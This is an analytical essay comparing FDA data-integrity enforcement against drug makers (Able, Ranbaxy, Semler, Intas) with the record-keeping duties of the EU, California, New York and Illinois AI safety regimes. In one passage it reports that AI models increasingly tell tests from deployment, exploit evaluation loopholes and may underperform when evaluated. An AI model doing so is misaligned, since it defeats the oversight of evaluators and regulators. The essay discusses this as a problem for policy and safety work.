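# Does mandated validation documentation improve safety? Pharmaceutical enforcement and the records of AI safety testing

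## What validation documentation is and who must now produce it

Validation documentation is the written evidence that a manufacturing process, an instrument or a laboratory test works reliably. Drug makers have had to produce it for about half a century. Before a plant relies on a steriliser, or on a method for measuring the drug in a tablet, its staff write down how they will check it, run the check, record the results and give the file to a department independent of production. Inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its counterparts abroad later read these files, and have repeatedly found some that were incomplete, backdated or invented.

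Companies that build the most capable AI models now have comparable duties. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a document on managing the risks of their models in 2025. Most of these efforts were still voluntary, but a few jurisdictions had begun to write them into law. By December 2026, the European Union had a code of practice in operation, and California, New York and Illinois had each enacted a law.

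Lawmakers have largely assumed that requiring companies to document their tests makes people safer. An analysis for the California Assembly described the state's law, SB 53, as relying on "transparency as the means of ensuring safety and accountability". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasoning. AI companies hold much of the relevant expertise, so the state lets them design their own risk management, asks for the evidence behind it and gives public bodies the means to check. Drug regulation works in much the same way, in that the company tests its own product and keeps the record, and the state reviews the record. The drug industry's experience is therefore worth studying, though with some large caveats about how far it applies to AI.

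### One tablet assay, from plan to signature

Suppose a plant makes a tablet that should contain 100 mg of a drug. (The numbers in this example are invented but typical.) An assay measures how much drug is really there. The analyst crushes some tablets, dissolves the powder and pumps the solution through a column that separates the ingredients, and a detector draws a peak for each one. The area of the drug's peak is proportional to its concentration, so the analyst compares it with the peak from a reference solution of known strength:

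content (% of label) = (sample peak area ÷ reference peak area) × (reference concentration ÷ nominal sample concentration) × 100

If both solutions have the same nominal strength and the areas are 1,232,500 and 1,250,000, the tablets contain 98.6% of what the label promises.

The plant will release or reject every future batch on numbers like that one, so it first has to show that the method gives the right answer. It starts with a protocol, a written test plan that the responsible people approve before anyone runs the test. The protocol lists the samples, the instrument, the number of repeats and the acceptance criteria, which are the results that will count as a pass. To test accuracy, the analyst might add 80, 100 and 120 mg of pure drug to blank tablet powder, three times each, and have to recover between 98% and 102% of the added drug every time. To test precision, the analyst might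 prepare six separate samples from the same batch, whose results must have a relative standard deviation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of no more than 2%.

The raw data come next. They are the first recording of each result, such as the printout from the balance, the file in which the instrument stored the peak, or the notebook page with the solvent's lot number, and every later table derives from them.

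Something usually goes wrong during validation. For example, the pump pressure might drop on the second day and one of the nine recoveries might come out at 91%. The analyst may not rerun the test without documenting the problem. A deviation report has to record what happened, which results it affects, what the investigation found and whether the run still counts. A summary report then lists each result beside its criterion, describes the deviations and states whether the method is valid. The plant's quality unit, which is independent of production and has the authority to reject a batch, approves the protocol at the start and the summary report at the end.

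Most of the value lies in the links between these documents. An inspector can trace the 98.6% in the report back to the stored peak, and from there to the weighing slip. The inspector can also compare the number of results in each document. If the protocol called for nine recoveries and the report contains nine, but the instrument's log shows eleven, somebody has to explain the other two. A record is auditable if an outsider can use it to reconstruct the work and notice what is missing, which a summary report alone does not allow, however honest it is.

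### Where the duty came from

The push for validation followed deaths from contaminated infusions. In 1970 and 1971 hundreds of patients in American hospitals developed bloodstream infections from intravenous fluids made by Abbott Laboratories, whose new bottle-cap liners harboured bacteria. In Britain in 1972 at least five patients died at a hospital in Devonport, Plymouth, after receiving contaminated dextrose solution. An official inquiry under Cecil Clothier found that trapped air had kept some bottles too cool in the steriliser. Samples from the batch had passed the manufacturer's tests.

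Testing samples was not enough to show that a batch was sterile. If 1% of the bottles in a batch are contaminated and the laboratory tests 20, the chance that all 20 are clean and the batch passes is 0.99 to the power of 20, or about 82%. Manufacturers therefore had to show that the process itself was reliable, with every position in the steriliser reaching the right temperature for long enough, every time.

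The FDA's 1978 manufacturing rules required written procedures, complete laboratory data and an independent quality unit. Its 1987 process-validation guideline defined validation as "documented evidence which provides a high degree of assurance" that a process will consistently meet specifications set in advance, a definition the industry still quotes. By the 1990s laboratories were storing their results on computers, where an analyst could overwrite a file without leaving a visible correction. The 1997 electronic-records rule, 21 CFR Part 11, therefore required an audit trail, which is an automatic, time-stamped log of who created, changed or deleted a record.

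These rules rest on the idea of data integrity, which means that records are complete, consistent and accurate over their whole life. In the early 1990s Stan Woollen, an FDA official, condensed it into a list that inspectors still use, ALCOA. A record should be attributable (it shows who weighed the sample), legible (someone can still read it in ten years), contemporaneous (the analyst wrote it while weighing the sample), original (the first recording, or a verified copy) and accurate. A file can meet all five criteria and still mislead if the analyst has left out the runs that failed. Later versions, usually called ALCOA+, add "complete", along with "consistent", "enduring" and "available".

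### The AI counterparts

AI developers mostly test for the opposite of what drug makers test for. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could give serious help with harm such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Evaluators give the model a set of tasks and score its answers, and the raw data are the full transcripts of what the model received and produced. The developer's safety framework sets out which risks to test for and what the developer must do in response to each result, so anything resembling an acceptance criterion is in that document. The system card, which the developer publishes with the model, reports the test results and the safeguards. Some developers also write periodic risk reports, in which they argue how much risk their models pose.

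The system card is the closest thing to a drug plant's validation summary report, but it has different readers. The validation report goes to the plant's quality unit and, perhaps years later, to an inspector who can demand all the underlying records. A system card goes to customers, journalists and competitors, most of whom have no power to obtain the records behind it.

The quality unit has only a weak equivalent in AI. Under the EU's code, a large developer can meet part of the rule on responsibilities by assigning an executive who does not run research or products to monitor risk management. The English text of the measure at artificialintelligenceact.eu does not give that executive the power to stop a release.

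### What the four regimes require

The EU's AI Act obliges providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the Code of Practice describes how a provider can show that it has done so. Signing is voluntary, but the European Commission reports that most of the relevant providers have signed, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, attributes the code's appeal to a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will take adherence as a sign of compliance with the Act. That seems a little too generous, because *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states in its opening that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

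The enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) supplied much of the wording for both the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the amended RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. All three state laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and put the heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage.

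California's law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and its amendments in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, adding a yearly independent audit, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls a significant step beyond the other two laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the staggered start dates. The Illinois column below follows the engrossed bill, which predates the signed act.

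| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write | Framework with risk acceptance criteria; Model Report with all relevant evaluation results and at least five random input and output samples per evaluation | Framework; transparency report summarising risk assessments and their results | As in California, but the framework must go into "detail" | As in California, plus a yearly report by an independent auditor |
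| Publish | Summaries of both, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | Both, with redactions; a materially changed framework within 30 days | As in California | As in California, plus the redacted audit report within 30 days |
| Keep | Descriptions and results of evaluations for 10 years after release; incident records for at least 5 | The unredacted version of anything redacted, for 5 years | As in California | As in California, plus the full audit report while the model is in use and 5 years after |
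| Send to an authority | Unredacted framework within 5 business days of approval; Model Report by release; first incident reports within 2 to 15 days | Summaries of risk from internal use, normally every 3 months; incidents within 15 days | Similar summaries; incidents within 72 hours; a statement of ownership and contacts | Similar summaries; incidents within 72 hours; redacted audit report; a statement of ownership and contacts |
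| Status, December 2026 | Voluntary; the AI Act duties behind it are enforceable since August 2, 2026 | In force | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Takes effect January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties start January 1, 2028 |
| Text | Samwald and colleagues; artificialintelligenceact.eu | AGORA | New York State Senate | Illinois General Assembly |

Compared with the drug plant's chain of documents, these rules vary widely in how close they come to requiring raw data. The EU code comes closest. A signatory must hand over every relevant evaluation result, explain how it ran and scored each test, and include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, can ask for more. Five samples out of what may be thousands let an outsider check whether the test resembled its description, but they won't reveal a missing run.

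California and New York require summaries. Their retention rule covers only what the developer removed from a published document, and neither statute requires a developer to keep the transcripts it summarized. A drug maker under the same rules would have the report but could discard the chromatograms behind it.

Illinois, by contrast, gives the auditor unredacted access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. But the audit covers compliance with the statute, which mainly requires a developer to follow a framework the developer wrote. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, in *Show Your Work* (2026), describes the audits as confirming that companies comply "with their own standards".

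A developer operating in all of these places can write one framework that covers them all. The evaluation organisation METR (2025) drafted a model framework that marks which clauses come from the EU code and which from SB 53, with separate sections for record keeping and public documentation. Some of the regimes may not last. An executive order of December 11, 2025 directs US federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains. The European Commission announced the AI Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The office used them within weeks, making its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from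 the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026).

### Conduct, harm and paper

A documentation rule can change conduct. An analyst who must sign and date each weighing stops estimating, and an AI lab that must describe its biological-weapons test runs one it would otherwise have skipped. A rule can also reduce harm, which is its purpose, so that fewer patients are infected and fewer models are misused. Or it can produce only paperwork compliance, in which people write more documents but work as before.

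These effects need different evidence, but people who defend or attack such rules often treat evidence of one as proof of another. Counting documents cannot distinguish changed conduct from paperwork compliance, because both produce documents. Changed conduct also leaves traces that nobody created for inspectors, such as instrument logs, rejected batches and postponed releases. Evidence of harm comes from infections, recalls and deaths. For AI, evidence of harm should be scarce for a long time, given that the state laws define catastrophe as 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage.

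Singer, Ziosi and colleagues argue that SB 53 should generate evidence for future policy, so the law might change what legislatures do rather than what developers do. This is a fair defence of a disclosure rule that leaves the labs' own work unchanged, but it holds only if the disclosures are true.

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, proposed a theory of why paperwork compliance happens without anyone planning a fraud. They argued that organisations adopt offices, plans and procedures partly because others regard these as the mark of a proper organisation. The resulting legitimacy brings money and protection. But the procedures often fit the daily work badly, and following them would make it less efficient, so organisations keep them for legitimacy and work differently in practice. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling. Managers then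 avoid looking closely and assume that everyone is acting in good faith. Schools were a favourite example, because administrators check teachers' certificates carefully but seldom watch them teach.

Meyer and Rowan's theory predicts that decoupling will be worst where outsiders have trouble judging the output. Anyone with the right instrument can assay a tablet again, so drug plants should be fairly resistant, yet inspectors have found falsified files in them. Hardly anyone outside an AI lab can repeat its dangerous-capability evaluations under the same conditions, so the theory predicts that ceremonial documents will be common in AI safety testing.

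In *The Audit Society* (1997), a study of the spread of auditing through British public life, Michael Power argued that auditors who cannot examine the work itself examine the system of controls over it, and that organisations respond by building systems that are easy to audit. The audit then produces comfort more reliably than knowledge. The Illinois bill is open to this criticism. It requires the auditor to assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff are responsible for carrying them out. It does not require the auditor to rerun an evaluation or read any transcripts, though the access provision would let a determined auditor ask to do so. Power also described an opposite failure, in which the audit does reach the work but changes people's conduct for the worse by bending it toward whatever the auditor can measure.

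*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell, 2012) distinguishes policies that nobody follows from policies that everybody follows faithfully but that have no bearing on the goal. A plant can validate every instrument as required and still injure patients through a hazard that no protocol mentions, and a lab can run every evaluation in its framework and miss the model ability that matters for safety.

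None of this proves that the AI laws will lead companies to produce empty files. Conscientious and cynical companies would both likely keep tidy files, so the theory can explain almost any file after the fact and is more useful for deciding where to look.

### Where the analogy breaks

Drug testing and AI testing are much more alike in how their records can be checked than in what a passing result means. An inspector can ask an AI lab whether a transcript is the original, whether someone altered it and whether other runs are missing, and can ask a drug plant about its records in nearly the same words.

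A tablet has a specification, and chemists and physicians can explain why 98.6% of the labelled dose is acceptable and 70% is not. No one can yet say at what score on a virology test a model becomes dangerous, and the state laws leave each developer to define its own thresholds. Capability tests also mostly err low, because a better prompt or tool may draw out an ability that the evaluators missed, whereas a well-run assay can err in either direction. The EU code therefore requires developers to document their "elicitation", the effort they made to bring out the model's full abilities.

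A drug plant also has a stable process. Validation uses past batches to predict future ones, and for years manufacturers customarily treated a process as proven after three good batches in a row. That inference works only if the fourth batch comes from the same process. A new AI model comes from new data and new training methods, and even a released model changes as its developer trains it further, connects it to more tools or gives it more computing power. Drug regulators have moved away from one-off proof, and in 2011 the FDA issued guidance that called for continuing verification throughout production. The EU code similarly requires providers to update the Model Report for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. But continuing verification of a drug process is mostly meant to detect drift, whereas changes to an AI model are usually deliberate and large.

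The last difference has no pharmaceutical precedent, because a tablet dissolves the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish between test settings and real deployment, and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. A laboratory could keep an original, complete and accurate record of such a test and still learn little about how the model behaves in use. The EU code's definition of deception includes a model detecting that it is under evaluation and under-performing.

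## What inspectors found in drug makers' records, 2005 to 2026

The FDA's record-keeping rules had been in force for more than 25 years when Able Laboratories collapsed in 2005. Able, Ranbaxy, Semler and Intas all had written procedures, quality staff and files of passing results, but inspectors eventually concluded that they could not trust any firm's files. The firms had falsified or destroyed records in different ways, and inspectors needed a different kind of check to detect each method.

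### Able Laboratories

Able made generic drugs in New Jersey. Its sales rose from about $54 million in 2002 to $103 million in 2004, and it credited most of the growth to new FDA approvals, according to the US securities regulator's complaint against Able's former head of quality (SEC, 2007). Each approval depended on test results from Able's own laboratory.

In the summer of 2005 inspectors compared the results Able had reported with the files still stored on its laboratory computers (FDA, 2005). One tablet of atenolol, a heart drug, had released 30.9% of its dose in a dissolution test that required at least 85%, but Able reported 102.8%. A sample of nitroglycerin tablets, which patients put under the tongue to relieve chest pain, contained 75.8% of the labelled dose, but Able reported 101.5%. One sample of the powder for a painkiller contained 238.5% of the intended amount of drug, and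 Able reported 103.2%.

Some of those first results may have been laboratory errors. Able's own procedure required the laboratory to investigate whether they were, but it skipped the investigation. Instead, analysts retested until a result passed, or adjusted the calculation. In one assay of the painkiller, an analyst changed the recorded sample weight until a result of 89.9% became 95.9%. The formula divides by the weight, so if nothing else changed, recording about 6% less powder than the analyst had used would have been enough. Elsewhere, staff cut and pasted the headings of printed chromatograms so that the injections appeared to run in sequence.

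The laboratory software kept the failing results and an audit trail, but the quality unit reviewed neither when it released batches. Able's annual reports to the FDA included only passing results. In March 2004 the company asked the FDA for permission to stop testing whether the painkiller's powder was evenly mixed. It left the initial failures of twelve batches out of the supporting data, and the FDA approved the request that September.

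Able recalled all 3,184 of its batches and filed for bankruptcy in July 2005. It said it had identified the problem and reported it voluntarily (Pharmaceutical Online, 2005), but inspectors had already been on site for more than two weeks when it suspended shipments. The company then proposed to revalidate its old data under new managers and have an independent consultant check the work. The FDA refused and required full new applications, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA Rejects Able Labs’ Plan To Return Products To Market*.

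Able's quality unit, which on paper was the independent department that the rules require, took part in the fraud. The Department of Justice's criminal charge against Dilip Patel, a quality-control manager, described a conspiracy that ran from 1999 to May 2005. It alleged that Shashikant Shah, the vice-president responsible for quality, had told Patel to have a chemist's results falsified. According to the SEC, Shah made $909,000 from Able shares while he knew about the practices. RAPS, the regulatory affairs society, reports that he received an 18-month sentence. Pink Sheet's *Able continues to plead guilty in criminal proceedings* (2007) records that six employees, all from quality control, had pleaded guilty by August 2007.

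### Ranbaxy

Ranbaxy was India's largest drug maker and sold generics in more than 150 countries. In August 2004 its head of research, Rajinder Kumar, asked Dinesh Thakur, an engineer on his staff, to compare the company's data with its claims to regulators. Kumar had just read a World Health Organization (WHO) inspection report on Vimta, a contractor that tested Ranbaxy's HIV drugs, which described identical results for separate patients. Katherine Eban's *Dirty medicine* (2013), a Fortune investigation based on more than 1,000 internal documents, reports Thakur's finding that Ranbaxy had fully and accurately tested eight of 163 products approved in Brazil since 2000. Kumar told a board committee that the company had fabricated some of the data for more than 200 products in more than 40 countries, and resigned within two days of the meeting. Thakur left in April 2005 and wrote to the FDA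 that August.

Ranbaxy's later guilty plea shows how false dates can make a test worthless. A stability test measures how fast a drug breaks down over its shelf life. The laboratory stores samples at a controlled temperature and humidity and tests some of them at set intervals, for example after 3, 6 and 9 months. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty* reports that the company ran tests due months apart on the same day or within days of each other, and gave the FDA false dates for them. Tests run so close together give almost no information about how fast a drug breaks down. Samples had also been kept in a refrigerator for unknown periods before testing. Drugs break down more slowly in the cold, so these could have looked more durable than they were.

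FDA inspectors gave the company's plant at Paonta Sahib a clean report in December 2004. In February 2006 they returned with Thakur's information and found that staff routinely discarded raw data, as a written procedure allowed, and that the stability chambers held stray samples with no logbook. They found this even though Ranbaxy had known for almost three months that they were coming. Thakur's former colleagues told him that senior managers were at the plants producing documents for the visit.

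The FDA stopped imports of 30 Ranbaxy products in 2008. In May 2013 a US subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, and the company paid $150 million in criminal penalties and $350 million to settle civil claims. Thakur, the whistleblower, received about $48.6 million. No executive faced criminal charges. Between the import ban and the plea, the FDA had let Ranbaxy sell the first generic version of Lipitor, a cholesterol drug, from a different plant. Eban puts those sales at $600 million in six months, more than the $500 million the company paid in 2013.

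To prevent a repeat, a court-supervised agreement of January 2012 required Ranbaxy to withdraw applications with false data, create an office of data reliability and pay outside auditors, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Files Consent Decree for Permanent Injunction Against Pharmaceutical Ranbaxy Laboratories*. FDA's *Regulatory Actions Against Ranbaxy and Sun Pharma* shows that the agency used the agreement to act against plants at Mohali in September 2013 and Toansa in January 2014. Staff at Toansa had retested failed materials until they got acceptable results, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA prohibits Ranbaxy's Toansa, India facility from producing and distributing drugs*. Able's laboratory had also retested failed materials this way a decade earlier.

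### Semler Research

Before selling a generic drug, its maker usually has to show that the drug reaches the bloodstream as the original does. Volunteers take one product and later the other, a laboratory measures the drug in their blood plasma over several hours, and a statistician compares peak concentration and total exposure. For each measure, regulators normally require the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the generic to the original to lie between 80% and 125%. Drug makers often hire contract research firms to run these studies, and Semler, in Bangalore, was one such firm.

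The FDA inspected Semler in December 2013 and September 2014 and issued no written observations either time, according to Redica Systems' *The Semler Complaint Against the FDA* (2018). In autumn 2015 the agency sent a team that included two investigators who had found falsified laboratory data elsewhere. The team found a spreadsheet on the company's server that described swaps of plasma between volunteers. In one study, it showed plasma from subject 41, who had taken the generic, in place of plasma from subject 10, who had taken the original. Such swaps bring the averages for the two drugs closer together, so a generic that should fail can pass.

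The inspectors asked Semler to plot the blood levels of each pair. In its April 2016 letter, the FDA listed 20 pairs and described their curves as almost identical. Two people rarely absorb and clear a drug so similarly. Semler replied that a routine repeat analysis of some samples had matched the first, which it thought could not happen if samples had been swapped. But the two analyses would also have matched if the laboratory had reanalysed plasma that it had already swapped.

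Semler sued for $50 million, claiming that an employee working with a competitor had planted the spreadsheet while colleagues were at lunch (Brennan, 2018, *A Rogue CRO Employee, a Suspect Spreadsheet, and now a $50m Lawsuit*). This is possible, since someone with access to the server could have searched the results for similar curves and built a spreadsheet around them. But it would be surprising to find 20 nearly identical pairs in one honest study. Semler also told the court that an independent audit had found no evidence of manipulation and that staff had followed every procedure. According to the FDA's letter, the consultants who did that audit found no direct evidence of swapping, but they saw the same odd patterns and could not explain them physiologically. Pink Sheet's *CRO Does Not Have Same Rights As Sponsor, Court Says* reports that a court dismissed the case on legal grounds,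 which did not settle who wrote the spreadsheet.

Semler's laboratory had weak controls. Three of its instruments had no audit trail switched on, analysts could delete and rename raw data, and inspectors found crumpled worksheets in a pile of rubbish. Outsourcing-Pharma's *WHO says Semler Research manipulated data and warns repeat studies may needed* (2016) reports that WHO's inspectors separately concluded that the manipulation pointed to collusion among staff. The FDA (2016) told drug makers to repeat every study they had commissioned from Semler. According to Pink Sheet, the agency had found no reports of serious safety problems with the affected drugs already on sale, but it stopped rating them as interchangeable with the originals.

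### Intas

In November 2022, FDA inspectors visited a plant in Gujarat, India, where Intas made injectable cancer drugs. They found plastic bags of torn and shredded records, including a truck full of them. A chemist admitted pouring acetic acid into a bin of slips from the laboratory balances. The FDA described a "cascade of failure" in the quality unit's control of documents.

Those slips were raw data, and Able's 89.9% result shows how much a weight can affect a result. Inspectors could recover Able's original number from a computer, but they could not know what the destroyed slips at Intas had shown, so nobody can say how many of the Intas plant's passing results were true.

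Intas stopped production at the plant, which had supplied roughly half of the cisplatin used in the United States. Many cancer centres ran short of cisplatin in 2023, and the shortage led the FDA to exempt some of the plant's drugs from an import ban. The shortage was the clearest harm to patients, and it is much less clear whether the plant's drugs were faulty.

### Five kinds of failure

The failures in these cases fall into five types, though one firm can have all five. An invented record describes a test that nobody ran. A backdated record gives a false time for real work. A deleted record existed until someone destroyed it. An unofficial duplicate is a second set of notes or files that staff keep outside the official system, usually because it contains the true results. A record that nobody reviewed may be complete and truthful, but it has no effect on the decision to release a batch.

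| Type | Example | What a check of the finished documents can catch | What takes original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | Ranbaxy's filings in Brazil | Results that repeat or match too well | Whether a sample and an instrument file ever existed |
| Backdated | Ranbaxy's stability tests | Signatures that conflict with other dated papers | The date in the instrument's own log |
| Deleted | Intas's balance slips | Gaps in numbered pages or notebooks | The missing result, if a copy survives |
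| Unofficial duplicate | Semler's spreadsheet, if genuine | Usually nothing | The second set itself, on a server or in a bin |
| Never reviewed | Able's audit trails | A missing reviewer's signature | Whether failing results were there to find |

Comparing finished documents with one another can expose problems. Down To Earth's *WHO issues notice to Chennai lab* reports that WHO inspectors found more than 67% of the heart traces in a trial at Quest Life Sciences, another Indian contract firm, were duplicates with the names and dates changed. Kathy Spreen, a physician at Ranbaxy's American office, grew suspicious because the blood curves for two of its products exactly matched the brand-name curves, when even two batches of the same drug give slightly different results. FDA investigators found that some Ranbaxy supervisors had signed for manufacturing steps on days when they were not at the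 plant. Able's log of notebooks had large gaps in its numbering.

Deletion and selective reporting are harder to catch this way because what remains in the report can still be consistent. A reviewer needs a count from a source that the report's author did not control, such as the instrument's log of runs.

Sometimes even the original electronic file does not reveal manipulation. FDA scientists describe such a case in *Reanalysis of Plasma Samples Collected from a CRO Reveals Possible Patterns* (2025). They suspected that a contract firm had made a failing study of rivaroxaban, a blood thinner, appear to pass, so they collected 2,392 of its stored plasma samples, developed their own method and measured the drug again. The comparison suggested that the firm had altered the volume of plasma it analysed. If an analyst puts 80 microlitres in a vial and writes down 100, the instrument records a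 concentration 20% too low, and the audit trail shows nothing wrong. The change can be detected only by testing the plasma again.

An official in California or New York could catch a summary that contradicts itself or an earlier one, but would have trouble proving that an AI developer had left out a test run, because both states let developers discard their transcripts.

### What the warning-letter counts measure

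Warning letters are the nearest thing to a statistical series on these failures. Consultants read each year's letters and count how many raise data integrity problems. The longest-running count is by Barbara Unger, whose *An Analysis Of FDA FY2018 Drug GMP Warning Letters* compared letters back to fiscal 2013. Excluding letters to compounding pharmacies, she found such problems in 79% of letters in fiscal 2016 and 57% in fiscal 2018, according to Cleanroom Technology's *Industry insight*. PharmaExcipients' *FDA Recap of Warning Letters, Import Alerts and Non-Compliances 2017* puts the share for fiscal 2017 at about 65%.

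Pazhayattil, Ingram and Bhimavarapu (2025), in *What 2025 FDA Warning Letters Tell Us About GMP Compliance*, found a share of only 15% in 85 FDA warning letters posted between January 1 and December 9, 2025. The share was 60% for plants in India, 21% for those in China and 10% for those in the United States.

The figures don't establish that the share fell from 79% to 15% in nine years, because they were not counted the same way. Even a small change in the counting period moves the share. For calendar 2018, which shares nine months with fiscal 2018, Pharmaceutical Online (2019) counted 42 letters out of 85, or 49%. The 2025 review covers makers of finished drugs and uses its own definition of a data-integrity finding. IntuitionLabs' *FDA Form 483 and Warning Letter Statistics FY2016-FY2026* (2026) nonetheless puts the 15% at the end of the older series and presents it as a share of all letters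 from fiscal 2025. *Trends In FDA FY 2025 Warning Letters* (Hartmann and Oestreich, 2026) reports 303 letters to drug and biologics firms that year, more than half of which did not follow an inspection. Many went to websites selling weight-loss drugs, and no inspector had looked at laboratory records in those cases.

The country figures are also based on few cases. Fifteen per cent of 85 is about 13 letters, and roughly five of those must have gone to American plants, which leaves about eight for the rest of the world. The Indian rate is therefore probably based on ten letters or fewer. The gap between India and the United States is large enough to take seriously, but one or two letters would change it substantially.

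Letters also depend on what inspectors notice, which depends on where they go and what they open. In fiscal 2021, when the pandemic kept most inspectors at home, the FDA sent 82 manufacturing letters, almost the same as the year before. Data-integrity citations still dropped, according to RAPS's *Remote inspections prompt drop in data integrity citations in FY2021*. It seems unlikely that laboratories became more honest that year. An inspector working remotely sees the documents a company sends and cannot open an instrument's hard drive.

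The rate of data-integrity findings also depends on which plants inspectors visit. Citeline's *First-Ever OTC Inspections Drove Surge Of FDA Warning Letters In FY 2019* attributes that year's rise in warning letters to first inspections of makers of over-the-counter products. The most common violation in the 2025 letters was failure to test the identity of ingredients, cited in 49 letters. A plant that doesn't run a test has no result to falsify, so a year in which inspectors visit many such plants will have a low rate of data-integrity findings regardless of how more sophisticated laboratories behave.

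Different inspectors can also reach different conclusions about the same plant. *As EMA Gives Ranbaxy Facility Banned by FDA the All-Clear* (Gaffney, 2014) reports that European officials announced they had found no serious issues at the Toansa plant a few months after the FDA banned its drugs. The plant may have improved between inspections, or the two teams may have examined different records.

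Some of the decline since 2016 is probably real. Many laboratories switched on audit trails and took away analysts' power to delete files during those years, which removed the easiest violations to commit and find. But better concealment or a change in inspectors' priorities would produce the same decline. Regulators would have to inspect a random sample of plants in the same way every year to measure conduct.

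### Why the failures recur

Regulators have given companies ample instructions on data integrity. The British regulator, the MHRA, issued guidance in 2015, WHO did so in 2016 (with a new version in 2021), and the FDA published a draft in 2016 and a final version in December 2018. All three organizations tell laboratories, in similar terms, to give each analyst a personal login, restrict who can delete data, review audit trails and keep every result, including failures.

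Guidance can help a firm that is confused about how an old rule applies to new software, but it does little to stop a firm that understands the rule and breaks it anyway. According to Pharmaceutical Online, the FDA did not rely on new requirements in the 2018 letters, because every deficiency already broke existing manufacturing rules. Able's laboratory had written procedures for failed tests, and the FDA found that analysts had not been routinely trained in them, but nobody needs training to know that it is wrong to paste one chromatogram's heading onto another.

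Financial incentives explain much of what inspectors found. The first company to challenge a patent on a brand-name drug in the United States can win six months as the only generic seller, at up to 80% of the brand's price. Once other generic sellers enter, the price falls to about 5% of the brand's, according to Eban. A failed validation batch that delays an application by a few weeks can therefore cost a company far more than the batch's ingredients. Ranbaxy saved time by testing small research batches and describing them to the FDA as much larger ones.

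A rejected commercial batch is a smaller but more frequent loss. Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that a batch is worth $300,000 and exposure would cost the company $500 million. Falsifying one result pays only if the chance that it leads to exposure is below 300,000 ÷ 500,000,000, or 0.06%. A company that acted as a single decision-maker would therefore nearly always reject the batch. But the supervisor who decides is responsible for this month's output, does not pay the $500 million, and may have left by the time anyone checks the records.

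The calculation also changes once a company has a history of false results. After several hundred, one more barely raises the risk, but an honest result may expose the earlier ones. Ranbaxy's managers were in that position in 2005. Regulators were asking for underlying data, and a company scientist refused to send a file for Spain because the archived data differed entirely from what the company had submitted. The managers moved production for the American market to another plant, where they could start generating honest data without admitting that the old data were false. The best explanation for why such frauds last so long may be that each year of false records makes stopping riskier.

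Staff who might have reported the problem had reason to keep quiet. Three months after Kumar's presentation, auditors spent ten weeks in Thakur's department. The company then accused Thakur of viewing pornography at work, but Thakur says someone faked the activity. At Able, Patel's instructions came from the executive who would normally have received a complaint. Fear of blame is a milder deterrent. When Able investigated a failed dissolution test, it blamed the analyst's technique without documenting any evidence. An analyst who has seen a colleague blamed for a bad batch may prefer to run the sample again. WHO's guidance urges managers to encourage staff to report mistakes, but an inspector can't easily verify that managers do this.

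Remediation often adds procedures without changing these pressures. Pazhayattil and colleagues found that the FDA recommended an outside consultant in 87% of the 2025 letters. Ranbaxy had hired consultants who warned it about manufacturing violations in 2003 and again in 2005, so it did not lack advice. New forms and second signatures are easy to show an inspector, but they add work for analysts whose production targets haven't changed. Meyer and Rowan's theory of decoupling predicts this kind of response. The FDA sometimes asks for more. In a case described in *FDA Warning Letter calls explicitly for CAPA*, the agency wanted a third party to interview current and former employees and the firm to assess whether its new controls worked. The second demand is more useful because a firm can't meet it by writing another procedure.

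### The case that the rules work

Defenders of the system can read this history as a success. Inspectors reconstructed Able's fraud because its software had preserved the failing results. A file on Semler's server and a comparison of stored measurements exposed its conduct, and the FDA could recheck the rivaroxaban study because the samples still existed. Without record-keeping rules, Able's analysts would have had no reason to forge a notebook, and the recall of 3,184 batches might never have happened. The cases are also a biased sample, because plants that keep honest records get little attention. According to Citeline, 75% of the over-the-counter firms that the FDA inspected for the first time in fiscal 2019 met the agency's manufacturing requirements.

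Much of this is right, and the four scandals do not show that documentation is useless. But most of the credit belongs to the rules about keeping original data. The reports companies sent to the FDA exposed none of these frauds, and Able's reports helped persuade the agency to drop a test. Detection was also slow. Prosecutors said Able's conspiracy began in 1999, six years before the collapse, and ordinary inspections of Ranbaxy and Semler had found nothing. Ranbaxy's exposure depended on Thakur. Redica Systems suspects that a tip also led inspectors to Semler, because they arrived before working hours, told staff not to fetch any documents and seemed to be looking for a particular file.

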